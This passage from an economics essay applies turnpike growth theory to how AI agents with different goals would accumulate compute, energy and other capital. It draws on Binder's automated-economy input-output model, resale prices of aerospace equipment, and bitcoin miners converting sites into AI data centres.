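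The builder should also wait until the last step to make mirrors. A mirror finished early multiplies by only 1.25 a period and uses up compute and energy, while the goods it was made from would have doubled. So the builder's mix is 50% compute one period before the end, 60% two periods before, and 56% three periods before. Further back, it soon becomes indistinguishable from the theorem prover's.

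The economy is still reducible after the engineer's discovery, since compute and energy can be produced without mirrors. But the slower growth factor of 1.25 no longer holds, because it depended on compute and energy being worthless at the margin, and they can't be worthless if enough of them can make a mirror.

The size of the recipe's inputs doesn't affect this conclusion, as Radner's value-loss argument shows. Suppose the builder starts on the ray, stays on it, and converts everything in the last period. The ray's mix contains too little energy for the recipe, so some compute goes to waste, and the builder gets six-sevenths as many mirrors as an ideally mixed stock of the same size would give. To match this, a rival plan can lose at most one-seventh of its potential growth, however long it lasts. If the recipe took 5,000 units of each good instead of 5, both plans would yield a thousandth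 as many mirrors, and the comparison would be unchanged.

The more of each good the new route requires, the longer a plan must be for that route to be worthwhile. If it requires 5 units of each, it uses less compute and energy in total than the old route when the plan has at least five periods left. If it requires 5,000 of each, the plan must have at least twenty periods left. Each tenfold increase in the requirement adds about five periods, because the advantage of general goods over mirrors compounds at 60% a period (2/1.25).

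In a slower-growing economy the wait could be very long. If general capital grew by 5% a year and specialised capital by 3%, a tenfold rise in cost would add about 120 years. Any route from general capital to the goal, however expensive, brings the agent back to the common mix if its horizon is long enough, but the horizon of an agent that expects to be replaced in ten years may be too short.

The route must also work at any scale. If the engineer's method relied on a rare mineral, the builder could make only its first few hundred mirrors that way and would again need old mirrors for the rest.

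### Things that can't be bought or rebuilt

A market can take the place of a recipe. Suppose no expensive recipe exists, but other people own mirrors and will sell them. For breeding mirrors to be as profitable as investing in compute and energy, the price of a mirror must rise by more than 60% each period, because the builder's general capital doubles in that time while its mirrors multiply by only 1.25. The builder then ends up with the same number of mirrors whether it buys them now and breeds from them or grows general capital and buys them at the end. So a single agent loses nothing by holding the common mix, as long as the market stays open and the agent is too small to move the price. The agents who want mirrors can't all do this at once, because somebody has to hold the mirrors in the meantime.

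Some goals depend on one particular object. Suppose an agent wants to own a certain Vermeer, and a copy won't do. It can have the painting next year only if it has it this year and provides guards and climate control, so s equals 1. If the agent already owns the painting and upkeep takes 0.1 units of compute and 0.6 of energy a period, it needs a general stock of 1.4 units to cover the upkeep forever. A larger stock would do nothing for its goal, so it has no reason to approach the turnpike.

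The case is different if somebody else owns the painting and is willing to sell. Say the price is 10 units now and rises by half each period. Ten periods later it is 577, but 10 units invested on the ray have become 10,240, so waiting makes the painting easier to afford. Now suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance each period that the painting burns or goes to a museum that never sells. After ten periods the chance that the agent can still buy it is about 35%, and if it can't, the 10,240 units are useless to an agent that wants nothing else. If it has the 10 units today, it should buy the painting today. The builder could accept a similar risk for more mirrors, but this agent wants only this painting, so not even another Vermeer would make up for losing it.

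Once the painting is in the museum, no amount of general capital can obtain it, theft and politics aside. The same is true of a living dodo, unless someone learns how to produce one, which general capital might help with. *Gale Economy with Investments and Limit Technology* (Panek, 2022) models an economy that can spend part of its output on widening the set of things it is able to make. In the model, more investment never makes the technology worse, and the planner knows what each investment will bring. An agent trying to produce a dodo would not know in advance what its research would yield. It might still want a large stock of general capital, because research takes compute and energy, but its reason for holding that stock would depend on how likely a discovery was.

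Time can also be the scarce ingredient. Suppose an agent wants thirty-year-old oak trees. Planting requires no old oaks, only seedlings that anyone can grow, so the agent can plant as many as its capital allows. With a forty-year plan, it can accumulate general capital for the first ten years but must then spend all of it on planting, because trees planted later will be too young. Von Neumann's model represents this as a chain of thirty processes with an immature tree at each stage. This allows convergence to the common mix, but the end phase must last at least thirty years. Two such agents with different slow goals would look alike for only a quarter of their plans, and an agent with a twenty-five-year plan would have no thirty-year-old oaks unless it could buy young trees.

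### Several mixes that grow equally fast

Even without goal-specific goods, an economy may have more than one best mix. Suppose there are again only compute and energy, but there is a second recipe for compute that takes 0.4 units of compute and 0.1 of energy. Like the other recipes, it uses half a unit of inputs in total. An economy that makes all its compute with the new recipe can double each period with a stock that is 80% compute. One that uses only the old recipe can double with 57%, and one that combines the two can double at any mix in between.

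A compute planner and an energy planner could then stay at 57% and 80% for centuries, or the reverse, without either wasting anything. They might stay there because of their starting stocks, a small advantage such as easy storage for one of the goods, or a small side benefit that only one of them cares about. On a single ray, a slight preference for holding compute would move an agent's mix only slightly, because any move away from the ray reduces growth. Here the same preference could move the mix by 23 percentage points without reducing growth.

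An agent need not settle on any one of these mixes. It can alternate forever between 80% and 48% compute while its total stock doubles each period. For example, 80 units of compute and 20 of energy can become 96 and 104, which can then become 320 and 80.

All these plans stay on McKenzie's facet, since every recipe they use breaks even at the ray's prices. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved that when each industry's technology is polyhedral (roughly, that it combines a finite number of recipes), all efficient paths lie exactly on this facet for most of the planning period. In the example, an observer can infer from this that no plan will leave goods idle in its middle years, but not how much compute a given agent will hold.

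Panek replaces the single ray with a bundle of equally fast ones, which he calls a multilane turnpike, and measures how far a path is from the nearest lane. He proves for the bundle what Radner proved for a single ray. To do this, he has to assume that any process that cannot expand every good at the top rate also earns less than the top return at the turnpike's prices. This assumption rules out the alternation between 80% and 48%, in which nothing ever makes a loss. In a later article, Panek proved the stronger result that once an optimal path reaches the multilane turnpike, it stays there, except perhaps in the last period.

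His 2022 theorem also requires a feasible plan that reaches the turnpike before time runs out. Without one, he remarks, the turnpike would be a highway with no connections to the local roads. The mirror economy shows that being able to leave the turnpike matters as much as being able to reach it. His planner can always leave because it places some value on every good on the turnpike, but the telescope builder can leave only if somebody knows how to turn compute and energy into mirrors.

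In the example, an agent can move between lanes by changing its compute recipe. Gale's condition excludes economies in which the lanes don't connect. Suppose seed corn doubles each period without using compute or energy, and nobody can turn any of the three into another. An agent that wants bread would hold only corn, and the theorem prover would hold only compute and energy. Both would grow their holdings as fast as the economy allows, but they would have no good in common. If they could trade corn for compute, each would have a reason to hold the other's goods.

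## The United States economy without human labour

The recipes for compute, energy and mirrors were imaginary, but governments collect data on real ones. Part 1 of Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of blog posts, uses American statistics to find the von Neumann ray of an economy in which robots and data centres do all the work. Binder trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He warns that he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the method, with heavy help from AI models and polished them less than the main text.

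### From purchase records to a growth rate

The US government regularly surveys what businesses buy and from whom, and publishes the results as input-output tables. Binder used the 2017 edition. Dividing what car makers spend on steel by the value of the cars they make gives the cents of steel used per dollar of cars. Repeating this for every pair of the 398 industries gives a table of about 158,000 entries, showing what each industry buys from every other per dollar of output.

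These recipes cover only what an industry uses up. A steelworks also needs furnaces and buildings, which last for years, so Binder built a second table showing how much capital each industry holds per dollar of yearly output and what that capital consists of. He added the roads, water systems and public power utilities that firms rely on but don't own, which raised the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. A third table covers depreciation, the cost of replacing what wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2–4%.

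Suppose there were only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output used up 50 cents of inputs and needed 80 cents of capital, a tenth of which wore out each year. After paying for inputs and 8 cents of replacements, the industry would have 42 cents of each dollar left to invest. Since each extra dollar of yearly output needs 80 cents of capital, the industry could grow at 0.42/0.80, or about 53% a year. With continuous compounding, it would double in about 1.3 years.

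With 398 industries, the same balance has to hold for every good. If x lists the outputs, A is the table of recipes, D the table of replacements, B the table of capital and g the growth rate, the condition is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, which leaves nothing for households or exports. This is an eigenvalue problem, like the one for compute and energy. Its solution gives the highest growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

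The last step replaces the workers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, working nearly around the clock, does the physical work of about four people. A server with eight AI chips, plus its share of the building, cooling and power supply, costs about $425,000 and does the mental work of about 130 workers. Each industry therefore replaces a dollar of yearly wages with about 5 cents' worth of data centre, plus about 10 cents' worth of robot where the work is physical. Robot making and data centres become two extra industries with their own recipes; for example, about half of a data centre's capital is semiconductors.

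### The mix that grows fastest

| How hard plants run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if replacing workers takes ten times as much compute and robots cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| No idle machines during existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with maintenance stops | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
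| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

Running plants for longer raises the growth rate because the same capital yields more output. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argued in *The Industrial Explosion* that fully autonomous factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year.

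The mix is very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share on the ray |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot making | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries produce about a tenth of output today and would produce more than three-fifths on the ray.

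Binder cautions against taking the shares too literally, because they use today's prices, which would shift a great deal as the economy changed. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he points out that the growth rate does not depend on which year's prices he uses, but the shares do. On the ray of the compute-and-energy economy, an agent holds four units of compute for every three of energy, which is 57% compute by value if a unit of each costs the same. If a unit of compute cost three times as much as a unit of energy, the same stocks would be 80% compute. A change in the price of machines could therefore change machinery's 17.1% share a lot, even if the quantity of machines stayed the same.

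Goods that only households buy drop out of the mix, because no industry needs them in order to grow. In Sraffa's terms they are non-basic, like the telescope mirrors, and an agent that wanted one of them might have to stock it long before the end. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself. With current methods, oil and gas extraction has the longest, at about six weeks. If all its other inputs were free, that industry could grow nearly eight times as fast as the whole economy. No industry in the tables multiplies as slowly, relative to the rest, as the mirrors did, so a planner could leave any of them until late.

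But each line in the tables averages many products, so it can conceal one that is slow to produce. A particular Vermeer has no line at all. Binder's production-time estimates in Part 3 allow 90 days for forestry, which is the time to fell and mill trees that are already standing. They leave out the thirty years it takes to grow an oak.

### How much of the mix is compute

Every industry in Binder's model buys compute, so compute easily meets the first condition for a goal-neutral bundle. Because the model has a single ray, agents with long plans and different goals would also want compute in the same proportion to other goods. That proportion is small, with data centres accounting for 0.5% of yearly sales. Their share of the capital stock would be larger, since a data centre holds about three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly sales. But making robots and compute free would raise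 the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61, which implies that together they make up no more than about a tenth of the economy's capital. On these figures, a theorem prover and a telescope builder that each ran a whole economy would both have far more invested in cranes, machine tools and half-built factories than in chips.

Data centres' small share of the mix depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker, which nobody knows. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that a million billion operations per second is plausibly enough to match the human brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, a $425,000 server would replace about one worker instead of 130. If it were a thousand times higher, replacing one worker would take about eight servers, worth $3.3 million, and data centres would make up most of the mix.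 All the capital in Binder's tables comes to a little over $200,000 per American worker. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed with a reader that a thousandfold higher cost could be a strong drag on growth, though he expected it not to last, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

Compute could also take a larger share if industries changed their recipes to use more of it. Today's recipes economise on labour because American wages are high. Binder estimates that robots and compute would do the same work for about 8% of the wage, so firms would want more of this automated labour and less other machinery. When he lets each industry adjust, using estimates of how easily factories substitute between labour and machinery, half the industries more than double their robots and compute per unit of output. He warns that these estimates come from small changes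 in wages and may not hold for such a large fall in the cost of labour.

The model also leaves out two uses of compute that matter for AI agents. It omits research, because Binder assumes that the work needed to create AI and robot workers is already finished. It also omits computing spent on the agent's own goal, such as the theorem prover's work on a theorem, because this counts as consumption, which the calculation sets to zero.

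Another limit is that Binder's planner runs the whole economy, while a real agent would own a small part of it and trade. At the ray's prices, every industry on the ray earns the same return, so an agent that invested only in chips would grow as fast as one that invested only in cement works. The technology would therefore determine the economy's mix of industries but not what each agent owns.

### Other technologies, other mixes

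Binder tests his result by changing the technology. The rates below assume plants that run around the clock with maintenance stops.

| Change | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 0.70 |
| Mining, oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.50 |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 |
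| New buildings take effect after one year | 0.60 |
| New buildings take effect after two years | 0.49 |

Oil accounts for most of the depletion problem, since reserves could not support an economy much more than twice the present size. Copper and nickel mines would need perhaps two or three times as much capital after several doublings, but metals as a whole would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

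Binder reports these growth rates without the mix that goes with each, but some of the shifts in the mix can be worked out. If buildings take two years to come into use and the economy grows at 0.49 a year, it will be about 2.7 times larger when a building begun today opens. Builders must therefore put up about 2.7 times as much, relative to the machines being installed, as they would if buildings were ready at once.

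The source of power changes the mix even more. The payback figures in Part 4 are for an economy that no longer has offices and other things only human workers need, and that grows at 1.15 a year with current energy sources. If its power stations put all their output into expanding the power supply, and everything else were free, the power supply could grow at 12.3 a year. Growing at 1.15 therefore takes about 9% of the electricity. In the solar version, the corresponding limit is 0.64 a year and the economy grows at 0.48, so about three-quarters of the electricity would go into building more solar power. Compute's payback time stays at about ten days in both versions. Energy is a modest part of the first bundle and dominates the second, although the agents' goals are the same in both.

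Binder also sketches more advanced solar panels, thin and designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, that could generate as much energy as it took to make them within days or weeks. Energy would then limit the economy much less, and he thinks it plausible that robots, vehicles and chips would become the constraint instead, because their supply chains are longer.

Older technology also changes the mix. In Part 3, Binder applies his method to US tables going back to 1947 and finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. American industry has saved labour partly by using more capital per unit of output, which is wasteful once labour is nearly free. A steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery is then better than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. When he lets a planner choose among recipes from five years for the 97 industries he considers comparable,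 the planner makes many heavy industrial goods with the oldest methods and most machinery with 1987 methods. Combining this choice with other changes to recipes, he puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year.

Binder also repeats the calculation for 18 OECD countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, growth rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. He takes this as a sign that the American result isn't a fluke. But similar growth rates don't imply similar mixes. In the economy with two compute recipes, stocks of 57% and 80% compute could grow equally fast. So the comparison gives no reason to expect agents using German and American methods to hold the same bundle.

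A bundle that is neutral between goals can therefore still depend on technology, and technology changes during any plan long enough for the turnpike to matter. Keeler found in 1970 that long, efficient paths stay close to each other most of the time even when production possibilities change from period to period, provided that producers can substitute smoothly among inputs. Binder's Part 1 doesn't meet this condition because it gives each industry a single fixed recipe, but the adjustable recipes in Part 3 come closer. Keeler also notes that the turnpike is difficult to compute when technology changes.

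The stranger watching purchases would therefore still see two agents with different goals move together, but nobody could easily predict what they would move towards. Keeler's result also covers only planners who face the same changing technology, so it doesn't apply to agents whose forecasts differ, like the two that disagreed about the new chip.

### Whose recipes, and whose wants

Binder's recipes come from firms with human staff and customers. When a mining company buys lunch for its workers, the cost is counted as an ingredient of ore. In Part 3, he removes from the tables what only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll services. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, with realistic delays for building and transport included. Some of the choices are crude. For instance, he guesses how much legal and accounting work exists only because firms employ people.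 He also keeps the advertising and property costs of today's hosting companies in Part 1's data-centre recipe, on the grounds that data centres would still use these services.

One commenter asked who would buy all this output, since people want only so much. Another replied that automated factories could keep growing without human customers, just as factories built on an alien planet could keep growing whether or not the native animals wanted the products. The first commenter then asked why the people in control would want that. Radner's theorem doesn't settle the question because it leaves out agents that can have enough, like the one that wants 32 paperclips.

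The ray also assumes that agents reinvest everything. In Binder's illustration, a standard model of saving cuts the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32, so nearly half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital goes to consumption. At that level of spending, the mix would depend on what consumers wanted, as it did in the compute-and-energy economy.

A forum user who posted a copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This objection matters more for the forecast than for the mix of resources. Even if nobody builds such an economy, the calculation shows what an agent would want if it could direct one and had only these recipes.

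### From today's mix to the ray

Machinery would have to grow from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long such shifts would take. Binder uses a simpler table with 71 industries and a planner who keeps American consumption at its present level and invests the rest. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities, which he regards as the best single measure of the economy's size, take 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now and 2.4 years if they run around the clock. The next two doublings are faster, taking 1.4 and 1.1 years in the around-the-clock case, by which time the economy is close to the ray.

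Binder writes that it hardly matters whether the planner wants electricity or shoes, because the turnpike theorem makes the early and middle years similar. His calculation doesn't test this, because he requires the planner to finish with the ray's mix. The results measure how quickly an economy can reach the ray, but not how planners with different targets would behave on the way. He could have run the model once for shoes and once for electricity and compared the two.

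Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save at most a few months, even if nearly all their value could be recovered. Most are in use supplying people, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

A fixed bundle might not last long after the economy reached it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to transform production with their inventions. In Part 2, the economy also needs about three doublings, or five to eight years, to come close to the ray of its 2017 recipes. Until then, agents would compete for whatever was furthest below its share on the ray. Binder predicts that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so these would be scarce whether an agent wanted to prove theorems or build telescopes.

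## Aerospace plants and bitcoin mines moved to new uses

A planner in a growth model changes direction by making different goods next period, but real owners also have to decide what to do with the goods they already hold. When a factory closes or a company changes its business, the prices buyers pay for its assets are evidence of how general those assets were. If a machine costs $100,000 to replace and sells for $90,000, an agent that bought it and then changed its goal loses little. If it sells for $5,000, the machine was close to goal-specific capital.

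Prices are an imperfect test because owners tend to sell when their whole industry is doing badly and the usual buyers are short of money. Comparing different kinds of equipment from the same plant, or different buyers of the same kind of equipment, is therefore more informative than an average price.

### Equipment from closed aerospace plants

American defence spending on aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to its 1977 level by 1995. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) tracked the equipment from three large plants in southern California that shut down because of the decline. They obtained the price and buyer of more than 20,000 lots, which sold for a total of $18.7 million. For 129 of the more expensive lots, all from one plant, they also knew what the company had originally paid. They adjusted those costs for inflation and age and compared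 them with the sale prices.

Apart from two very large structures, the aerospace plants' equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Faulty machines probably don't explain the low prices, since the plants closed because the Cold War had ended and the owners sold all their equipment. Prices varied widely by type of equipment.

| Type of equipment | Estimated sale price per dollar of replacement cost |
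|---|---|
| Forklifts and similar vehicles | 58 cents |
| Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines | 37 cents |
| Measuring instruments | 37 cents |
| Ovens, computers and other items | 31 cents |
| Profilers, which cut large sections of wing or fuselage | 16 cents |
| Two very large structures that had to come apart for sale | 4 cents |

Some of these groups are small, and the forklift figure, which comes from six lots, could easily be off by ten cents or more. But the groups fall in the order we would expect if specialisation lowers the price, since a warehouse can use a forklift but few firms outside aerospace need a 75-foot profiler.

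A versatile machine can also have features that only one industry wants. A company outside aerospace bought a wind tunnel and rented it for $900 an hour to bicycle-helmet designers and architects studying the wind between buildings. The tunnel could produce winds of 270 miles per hour, which hardly any of these customers needed, and the owner could not sell the unwanted power separately.

Aerospace firms made less than 1% of American businesses' equipment purchases in 1993, but they bought 24% of this equipment by value. They also paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable items. The premium was about 100% for a new machine tool and disappeared for one thirty years old. Ramey and Shapiro regard these premiums as a lower bound on what specialisation is worth, because the whole industry was shrinking. Even so, three-quarters of the equipment left aerospace, much of it for metalworking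 firms and machinery dealers.

How much an owner recovered also depended on how long it could wait. The first plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months negotiating private sales before holding an auction. Aerospace firms bought two-thirds of the privately sold equipment by value, but only a tenth of what the three plants sold at auction. The second plant's owner was heavily in debt and went straight to auction, where less than 5% of its equipment went to aerospace buyers. So fungibility depends partly on the owner. An AI agent with a month left to finish its task should value its equipment at auction prices.

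Specialised equipment can become useful to other industries later. Some machines nearly fifty years old sold for a large fraction of their original cost. Only aircraft makers used them when they were new, but other manufacturers had since found uses for them, and the machines were no longer made.

For comparison, the article reports that aerospace workers who left their employers and stayed in work in California earned on average 4–5% less than before, though a quarter of them lost 15% or more. It also reports that used airliners sold between 1978 and 1991, while air travel was growing, lost only about 3% of their value beyond normal ageing, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. An airliner is only useful for flying, but any airline can fly it, and many airlines wanted one.

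### Resale values in other industries

Aerospace might be unusual, although an auctioneer told Ramey and Shapiro that its equipment was among the easiest to sell to other industries. Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* collects estimates of what companies' assets would sell for in nearly fifty industries. The estimates come from filings in Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a bankrupt company keep operating while it reorganises. The company must by law report what its assets would bring if it closed and sold them over six months to a year. Kermani and Ma found usable reports for about 400 public companies that filed between 2000 and 2018.

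In the average industry, buildings and equipment would sell for 35% of their book value, which is their cost less depreciation. The figure is 62% for transportation services, 50% for electricity and gas, 24% for communications and 4% for car dealers. But car dealers could recover 88% of the value of their inventory, because cars are easy to move and many buyers can use them, while a showroom's fittings suit one business in one building.

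Most of these numbers are appraisers' estimates, and a company that hopes to survive has some reason to make liquidation look bad. Kermani and Ma checked them against actual sales. Their figure for aircraft manufacturing equipment is 32%, close to Ramey and Shapiro's 28%. Banks also lend about 20–30% of the book value of such assets, which suggests they expect similar prices.

Kermani and Ma then measured how costly each industry's assets are to move, how much design work goes into them, and how fast they wear out. These attributes explain nearly 40% of the differences between industries in how much of their value assets recover. By their estimate, an asset that cost nothing to move, needed no custom design and never wore out would recover about its full value. An asset can therefore be specific to a place, a use or a period of time, and all three kinds of specificity appear in the bitcoin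 mines.

Their results for intangible assets, such as licences, patents and brands, are less secure. They report recovery rates above 100% for intangible assets in some industries, including food and clothing manufacturing. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, argue that these high rates come from counting money raised by assets that were never on the balance sheet. For example, a brand that a company built itself may sell for millions despite having no book value. This dispute matters more for an AI agent than for a steelworks, because much of what an agent builds up could be software and data.

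An agent that sells its old equipment for 28 cents on the dollar must grow by a factor of about 3.6 to get back to where it started. That takes about 1.6 years in Binder's automated economy, which grows at 0.79 a year, and 26 years at 5% a year. In a fast-growing economy, an agent could write off the wrong equipment and reach the common mix within a couple of years, but in one like today's it would usually do better to keep what it has. Ramey and Shapiro describe an aerospace facility that ran at very low output for almost a decade without selling any equipment, and they think this may have been the best choice.

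Profilers don't keep an agent off the common mix forever, because it can buy a new one when it needs one. Goal-specific capital has that lasting effect only if it multiplies slowly and nobody can make it without more of the same. The resale losses are a reason to wait to buy a profiler until the goal is near and certain. An agent that must buy early can sometimes pay more for flexible equipment. One car factory told Ramey and Shapiro that it had paid 10–15% extra for machine tools it could easily reconfigure.

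### Bitcoin mines that became AI data centres

Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoins by repeating one calculation an enormous number of times, hoping to be the first to reach a result that the network accepts. Their chips can do only that calculation. A mine also needs land, a substation and an agreement with a utility for a large supply of electricity. Since 2024, some mining companies have been turning their sites into data centres for AI.

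One of them is Core Scientific, an American company with sites in seven states. In October 2025, Core Scientific (2025) announced that it intended to convert its remaining mines to hosting, in which customers bring their own computers and pay for space, power and cooling. It planned to keep its access to power but sell the mining machines for as much as it could get.

| Asset | What the company did with it |
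|---|---|
| Power connections and sites | Kept them and bought more |
| Mining buildings | Began converting them for AI computers, at great cost |
| Mining machines | Planned to sell them; still ran some at two sites in late 2026 |
| Bitcoins | Sold nearly all of them to help pay for construction |

Core Scientific (2026) reported on 5 November that its hosting revenue rose from $15.0 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $215.4 million in the same quarter of 2026, out of total revenue of $232.9 million. In the 2026 quarter, the company earned $12.3 million from mining bitcoin for itself and spent about $19.8 million on it, including depreciation on the machines, according to the newsletter article *A Bitcoin Miner Sold 3,374 BTC and Kept Just 32* (inbitcoinwetrust, 2026).

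The conversion was expensive. The figures below cover the first nine months of 2026, and capital spending includes purchases of land.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital spending | Capacity earning hosting fees at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | $389 million | 225 megawatts |
| Second | $798 million | 395 megawatts |
| Third | $985 million | 485 megawatts |

Core Scientific (2026) reported in its May results that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, paid $130 million of the first quarter's spending under its hosting contracts. Over the next two quarters, Core Scientific spent nearly $7 million for each megawatt that began to earn fees, although some of this went on land and unfinished halls. The value that survived the change was mostly the right to draw a large amount of power at a particular site, and nearly everything around it had to be new.

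Of Core Scientific's assets, its bitcoins remained the most useful after the change. The company sold 3,374 of them in nine months for $286.8 million, or about $85,000 each, and had 32 left. The mining chips could only mine bitcoin, but the proceeds could pay for transformers, concrete or anything else.

Other miners also moved into AI. Protos' *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?* (2026) lists TeraWulf, Applied Digital, Ionic Digital and Bitfarms. Bitfarms renamed itself Keel Infrastructure and planned to wind down its mining in 2026 and 2027. By late November, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026), Core Scientific was due to leave mining by 31 December, and CleanSpark had signed an AI lease worth $6.6 billion. Few listed companies still relied on mining alone.

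Share prices don't clearly show how much the move was worth. Protos found that companies that had switched did slightly better during 2026 than those that still mostly mined, but the two groups largely moved together. Many of the remaining miners were also signing AI leases, so investors may have been valuing their sites for AI use too.

Some of the displaced machines may be mining elsewhere. The United States' estimated mining capacity fell by about 14% in a year, while the world total held steady between the second and third quarters of 2026. inbitcoinwetrust (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power*, warns that these figures don't show that machines moved between countries, and that AI is only one possible cause of the fall. Still, mining machines are easy to ship, and anyone with cheap electricity can run one. A substation can supply almost any industry, but only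 nearby.

### How general compute is

A general processor can run a theorem prover in the morning and design telescope mirrors in the afternoon. Its owner can change its purpose by loading a different program, without having to sell it. In that respect it is more like the aerospace workers than the profilers. A mining chip, by contrast, can do only one calculation, and once mining stops being profitable, only a more optimistic miner or one with cheaper electricity will want it.

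Chips built for one kind of AI model fall between the two. Suppose a chip runs only transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and does twice as much work per dollar as a general processor. Both chips last five years, but the specialised chip becomes worthless if developers switch to another kind of model. The switch can't happen in the first year but could happen in any later year. The specialised chip is the better buy if the chance of a switch is below about 36% a year.

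This calculation doesn't include the agent's final goal. If the theorem prover and the telescope builder both run on transformers and make the same forecast, they will buy the same chip. A chip can therefore be specific to a technique and still be neutral between goals. The same was true of the mining chip while mining was profitable, because an agent with any goal could have used the money.

Goals matter more when they need different kinds of calculation. Simulating how a mirror bends under its own weight may require high-precision arithmetic, but many AI chips are designed for speed at the expense of precision. The telescope builder might want some processors that the theorem prover has no use for, so two agents with the same dollar value of compute may hold different machines.

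Chips lose value quickly, whatever they can run. Ramey and Shapiro cite estimates by the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff that industrial machinery loses about 12% of its value a year, and computers and cars up to 30%. At 30% a year, a computer keeps about a third of its value after three years, a sixth after five and 3% after ten. These estimates date from the 1990s, and AI chips could lose value faster or more slowly. At the same rate, an owner who took between six months and a year to sell would lose 16–30% of the chips' value, before any discount for a poor match with the buyer. Export controls can also rule out some buyers.

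An agent that expects to need a great deal of compute in ten years should therefore buy chips now only if it can put them to work in the meantime. In Binder's economy such work is plentiful, because new chips help to produce more capital, yet data centres make up only 0.5% of output on the ray. An agent in today's economy may have no such investment open to it, but it can rent compute when it needs it and leave the depreciation to the owner. Compute is useful for nearly every goal, but whether owning it is worth the cost depends on what the agent can do with it over the next few years.

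### Why energy is general in use but tied to place

A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same whether it runs a glass furnace or a server, so a change of goal doesn't reduce its value. But electricity is expensive to store and needs a line to carry it. In the third quarter of 2026, Core Scientific passed on $57.6 million of electricity costs to its customers without a markup and charged them $157.3 million in licence fees for its facilities. For every dollar of electricity, customers paid about $2.70 more to use it in those facilities.

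A resource's location matters more for some goals than for others. The theorem prover can put its servers beside a power station in North Dakota and send the proofs anywhere by cable. The telescope builder needs furnaces, glass, skilled workers and eventually a clear sky, and it has to transport its mirrors physically. Both agents need energy, but a remote power connection would be worth much more to the theorem prover.

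The same grid connection can suit one use better than another. A bitcoin miner can switch off its machines when electricity is scarce or expensive and restart them later, though it loses some bitcoins. Customers who host AI systems generally want power all the time, so they need firm capacity, which is supply that the utility commits to provide even when demand is high.

The price of firm capacity is some of the best evidence that power limits AI data centres. In August 2026 Core Scientific paid $444.3 million for a company that owned about 40 acres next to its data centre in Muskogee, Oklahoma, along with a substation and agreements for up to 440 megawatts. That is about $1 million per megawatt, before the cost of building data halls. The seller would receive another $40 million, at the same rate, if 40 more megawatts of firm capacity became available by 31 December. A draft US Department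 of Energy study, cited by inbitcoinwetrust, also lists data centres among the loads that create a need for more transmission lines.

But $1 million per megawatt is small compared with the revenue the capacity can bring in. In July, Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements with the chip maker AMD for about 530 megawatts, with more than $14 billion of potential revenue, or about $26 million per megawatt ($1.8 million a year). At the Oklahoma price, the land and power connection would cost less than 4% of that total. If connections were so scarce that nobody could build without bidding for one, sellers could presumably demand a much larger share. The Oklahoma price may be unusually low, though, because the land was next to a site the buyer already owned.

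Construction was also holding the company back. It had leased about 1.1 gigawatts to customers by July, but less than half was earning fees at the end of September, and work was under way at five sites. Some of the remaining capacity may still need power, and some may need buildings, transformers or cooling equipment. Where grid connections are scarce, builders can generate their own electricity on site, usually from gas, but they are then limited by cost and by how quickly turbines arrive.

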